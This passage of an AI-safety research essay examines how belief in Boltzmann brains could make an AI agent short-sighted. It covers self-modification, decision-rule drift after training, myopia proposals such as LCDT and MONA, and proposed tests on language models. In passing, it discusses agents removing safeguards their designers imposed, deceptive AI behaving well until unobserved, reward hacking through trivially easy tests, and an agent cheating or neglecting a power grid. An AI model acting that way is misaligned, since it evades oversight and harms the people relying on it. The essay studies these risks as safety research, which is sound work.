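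An agent that can revise its own reasoning has a motive to remove a fixed ceiling. Suppose its credence in B is 0.005, and it is about to see the result of an experiment. One possible result is 900 times more likely if B is real, so by Bayes's theorem it should raise the credence to about 0.82, but the ceiling would hold it at 0.01. The agent can foresee this, so by its current credences it should expect to make better decisions without the ceiling. A low prior is more durable, because the agent uses the prior itself to judge whether to change it. But if the designers' only reason for the low prior was cognitive instability, the agent might accept Elga's argument that the instability is an illusion and drop the prior.

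### Several self-locating rules at once

Designers could instead make the agent assume that its records are accurate. In *A relatively brief explanation of Boltzmann brains*, Yudkowsky argues that we are justified in treating our orderly experience and memories as more than a coincidence. For an AI, though, false records are an ordinary possibility, because developers test AI systems in invented situations. The agent should therefore assume only that its records did not form by chance. If it assumed that they were accurate, it could never notice that somebody had tampered with its logs.

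A less drastic safeguard keeps several rules in play. Nobody seems to have published a worked-out version, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the agent gives a fifth of its credence to each of these rules:

- self-sampling among all intelligent observers
- all the weight on ordinary observers
- indifference as Carroll uses it
- Neal's own rule plus indifference
- self-sampling plus self-indication

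For a reward fifty years away, the survival weights are about 1, 1, 0.775, 0 and 0, which average 0.555. The agent will wait if the later reward is at least about 1.8 times as large as an immediate one, so it still exercises and saves for the future.

Averaging the rules fails if one of them can raise the stakes as well as the probabilities. An agent that wants to help all its copies would count about exp(10^122) of them under the self-indication assumption, so that rule would in effect decide the outcome even with one-fifth of the weight. Designers could prevent this by giving each rule one vote. Long-term plans would then beat an immediate pleasure by three votes to two, but the result depends on which rules the designers include. Adding a second version of Neal's rule would produce a tie.

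The agent might also become convinced that one rule is right and give it all the votes. There is some informal evidence that argument can sway language models like this. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports the answers of seven leading models to the Sleeping Beauty problem in early 2026. All seven gave tails a credence of 2/3, the answer that goes with the self-indication assumption. After reading a series of posts for the other side and talking through the reasoning, Claude sometimes switched to one half, with 55 per cent confidence. A model that applied its original answer consistently to universes A and B would have the shortest planning horizon of all, but giving the usual answer to a famous puzzle is weak evidence that it would apply it there.

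### Goals about the outside world

Bare Boltzmann brains don't affect the choices of an agent that cares only about results in the outside world. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) shows one way to build such goals. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the model instead of directly from the observations. Hibbard compares this to an owner caring about dogs that are out of sight. The owner believes they are resting in the kitchen and cares about how they are rather than what the owner can see.

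Hibbard proposed the method to stop agents from tampering with their own senses to obtain rewards, but it also suits this problem. Its weakness is that designers must describe what they value before the agent has learned its model. They might supply names, pictures or measurements for the agent to match to things in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

The opposite danger in universe B is that a goal matches too much. A goal of helping humans also applies to every person in a fluctuated room, which brings back the conflict between nearby and distant benefits. Designers would have to restrict the goal to people who descend from an evolved population, and the agent would need to understand that distinction.

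Goals have one advantage over limits on belief because an agent usually has a reason to keep its goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of a change and judges them by its current utility function. Such an agent, if it wants to cure a disease, won't choose to give up that goal, because fewer people would recover. For the same reason, it has a motive to correct a false belief about cosmology if doing so would help cure the disease.

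Real systems may not meet these conditions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that some common learning algorithms don't evaluate future scenarios with their current utility function, and others can't predict how a modification would change their behaviour. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) finds that an agent with inaccurate knowledge keeps its goals, but one that chooses imperfectly can drift from them exponentially as it modifies itself. Today's developers also can't write a language model's goals as a formula, and instead train the model and then test which goals it seems to have.

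### Decision rules can drift

An agent with goals about the world won't put off its work forever if it chooses policies instead of single acts, but training a model for something else can change how it makes decisions. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports an experiment in which the language model Kimi K2.6 played games against copies of itself. If both copies cooperated, each earned one point, and if both defected, each earned nothing. If only one defected, it gained two points and the other lost one.

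The training compared each answer's score with its group's average. In groups that mixed cooperation and defection, defectors always scored above average, so the training reinforced their reasoning that an agent's choice has no effect on its copy. After 70 steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that the correct theory was causal decision theory, which considers only what an act causes. On 130 questions about decision theory, 24 of its answers moved to the causal side and two moved the other way.

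The researchers designed the games to produce this effect easily, and they don't know how strong it would be in ordinary training. Even so, designers who rely on a decision rule should check for it again after every round of training.

### Ignoring hypotheses in which nothing matters

*The (Boltzmann) Brain-In-A-Jar*, a reply to Yudkowsky's *Forcing Anthropics*, proposes ignoring any possible state of the universe in which your actions make no difference to your utility. Imagine you are on a runaway train with two buttons, marked "eject" and "self-destruct painfully", and a reliable informant tells you there is a 50 per cent chance that both are fake. You should press "eject", even if the chance is 99 per cent or unknown. The author expects any AI we build to use this rule, so there is "no danger of AIs having existential Boltzmann crises".

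The rule is sound, and an agent that maximizes expected utility already follows it, so it has no motive to remove the rule.

But the rule excludes fewer hypotheses than the author suggests. Neither it nor Armstrong's advice to choose as if you will survive helps with fluctuations that last long enough to enjoy a small pleasure, such as eating chocolate.

Designers could strengthen the rule to exclude hypotheses in which acts matter only a little. Suppose the agent ignores any hypothesis whose stakes are less than a thousandth of the highest stakes it can imagine. It will then choose a million units of good in the world over one unit of its own happiness, however likely it is to be a Boltzmann brain. But an office assistant with this rule would ignore tomorrow's deadline as soon as it thought of a plot to destroy the city, even if the plot had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being real.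 These choices would be bad by the assistant's own standards, so it would have a reason to remove the stronger rule.

Designers could also make the agent act only on its most probable hypothesis, as Hibbard's agent does with its model of the environment. With credences of 0.775 in universe A and 0.225 in universe B, such an agent would behave as if A were certain. If new evidence raised its credence in B to 0.51, it would suddenly behave as if B were certain.

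The author's expectation is most plausible for a system that drives a car or sorts parcels, which has no reason to consider cosmology. An AI that helps cosmologists can't ignore universe B, because ordinary people live there too and would benefit from a correct answer. It can ignore only the possibility that it is a bare brain in that universe. To do this, it has to use that hypothesis when making predictions but not when making choices, and separate facts about the universe from facts about its own location.

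Current language models have no explicit rule for discarding hypotheses, and they learn from text that includes both this argument and momentism. Ebtekar and colleagues cite evidence that the most advanced models roughly approximate universal induction, in which case they should regard themselves as ordinary. This evidence is a better reason for optimism than expecting designers to add the rule, but it doesn't show how a model will respond when given a persuasive argument.

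### Would short-sightedness be harmful?

Some alignment researchers want short-sighted, or "myopic", systems. The main reason, given in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, is that deceiving people usually requires planning ahead. If an AI has bad goals and can't tell whether it is still in training, it might behave well until it thinks nobody is checking. A myopic AI with the same goals would misbehave at once, and its developers would catch it.

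Under the post's proposed decision theory, an agent assumes that its act can't influence other agents' decisions or its own later ones. It therefore sees no point in manipulating anyone or modifying itself. This also severely limits what it can do, because it sees no point in asking a person to open a door. Relaxing the assumption even slightly brings back self-modification. When the agent can consider its effect on just one further decision, it modifies itself in most of the test problems where it can.

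Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, put the short-sightedness into training instead. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action partly for what it leads to later. MONA rewards an action only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer judges it will be in the future. The overseer must judge this without seeing what the action led to.

In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. Under MONA, its measured score was lower, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. MONA can't prevent undesirable behaviour that is rewarded within a single step. A system trained this way also won't discover excellent long-term strategies that its overseers don't understand. The researchers didn't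 recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that a naive version might produce agents incapable of long-term planning.

An agent that is short-sighted because of a belief in Boltzmann brains has no overseer to supply the foresight it lacks. If it ran a power grid, it might skip maintenance because it expected to dissolve before anything broke. It would also be harder to deter. Suppose cheating gains it 1 unit now and carries an expected penalty of 10 units next year. The penalty deters the agent only if its survival weight is above 0.1. Carroll's weight of 0.775 is high enough, but under self-sampling plus self-indication the weight is too low, so the agent would cheat.

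The belief could also change. While the agent expected to dissolve, it would misbehave openly or skip long-term schemes, and developers might conclude that it couldn't scheme. If physicists then showed that empty space never produces brains, the agent's planning horizon could suddenly grow from a second to decades, and the earlier safety tests would no longer apply. LCDT's decision rule and MONA's rewards don't depend on the agent's beliefs about dark energy. But *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* warns that simply limiting how far ahead an agent plans can fail if the agent is unsure which observer or moment it is.

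Designers could reward the model for completing long tasks during training. This would weaken any habit of neglecting such tasks, whatever the model believes about cosmology. It would help less if the model only starts taking the argument seriously after training, for example when a user presents it.

### Testing language models

A limited search found no published test of whether the Boltzmann brain argument changes how language models reason or act. DTBench, the main benchmark for decision theory, covers a different problem. Epoch AI describes it as 537 multiple-choice questions about situations where an agent's decision gives information about what similar agents will do.

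The closest experiment is *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, which concerns Bostrom's idea of a "cosmic host", a set of advanced civilizations whose norms an AI might follow. The experiment gave models a document that expressed either a 10 or a 90 per cent credence in the host, then asked them to choose between human welfare, reducing suffering and following the host in 30 fictional scenarios. With the 90 per cent document, Gemini 3 Pro chose the host 17 percentage points more often than with no document, while Claude Opus 4.6's rate changed by only 3 points. A document with reasoning about policies but no cosmic content changed Gemini's rate by 25 points. Most results come from only three runs, but the comparison shows why a test should separate a cosmological claim from the reasoning that accompanies it.

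Researchers already have ways to measure a model's patience. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses forced choices between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) uses 768 requests for advice on such offers, combining 12 delays, 8 ratios between the two sums and 8 overall sizes.

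The answers can be hard to interpret. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that most models' choices don't fit any normal pattern of discounting. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model explains that it has no preferences of its own and based its answer on how impatient people usually are. Models may also react to signs that they are being tested. In one *Value Leakage* (2026) experiment, adding a sentence telling models that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias under study.

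A useful test could combine these methods. Before the 768 choices, a model would read one of five texts:

- nothing
- a neutral passage about dark energy
- the Boltzmann brain argument, with a 10 per cent credence that everyone involved will dissolve within an hour
- the same argument with a 90 per cent credence
- a plain statement of a 90 per cent risk of dying within an hour, with no cosmology

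A model that followed the argument would show a single drop in survival weight, so it would require the same increase in reward to wait a day as to wait a decade. The reward would have to be 1.11 times as large if the probability of being a Boltzmann brain were 10 per cent, and 10 times as large if it were 90 per cent. The model would still prefer 110 dollars in eleven years to 100 dollars in ten. A model that had merely become impatient would probably take the 100 dollars, and would require larger rewards for longer delays. Comparing the last two texts would show whether the cosmology had any effect beyond that of the fear of dying.

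The test should also give the model a task to do, because what it recommends may differ from what it does. Suppose a coding agent has 100 actions. It can use each one to fix a fault for 1 point, or spend the first 20 building a tool that makes every later fix worth 2. Building the tool earns 160 points instead of 100. Now suppose the agent reads that it has a 90 per cent chance of dissolving after 20 actions. If it wants points for itself, it should expect 28 without the tool and 16 with it, so it should skip the tool. If it wants to help the program's real users, whom a fluctuation can't reach, it should expect 10 without the tool and 16 with it, so it should build the tool. Running both versions would show whether goals about the outside world protect an agent's long-term plans.

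Finally, researchers could tell the same model that new evidence rules out fluctuations in empty space and give it the task again. If it returned to building the tool for its own points, its short planning horizon would have depended on the belief.
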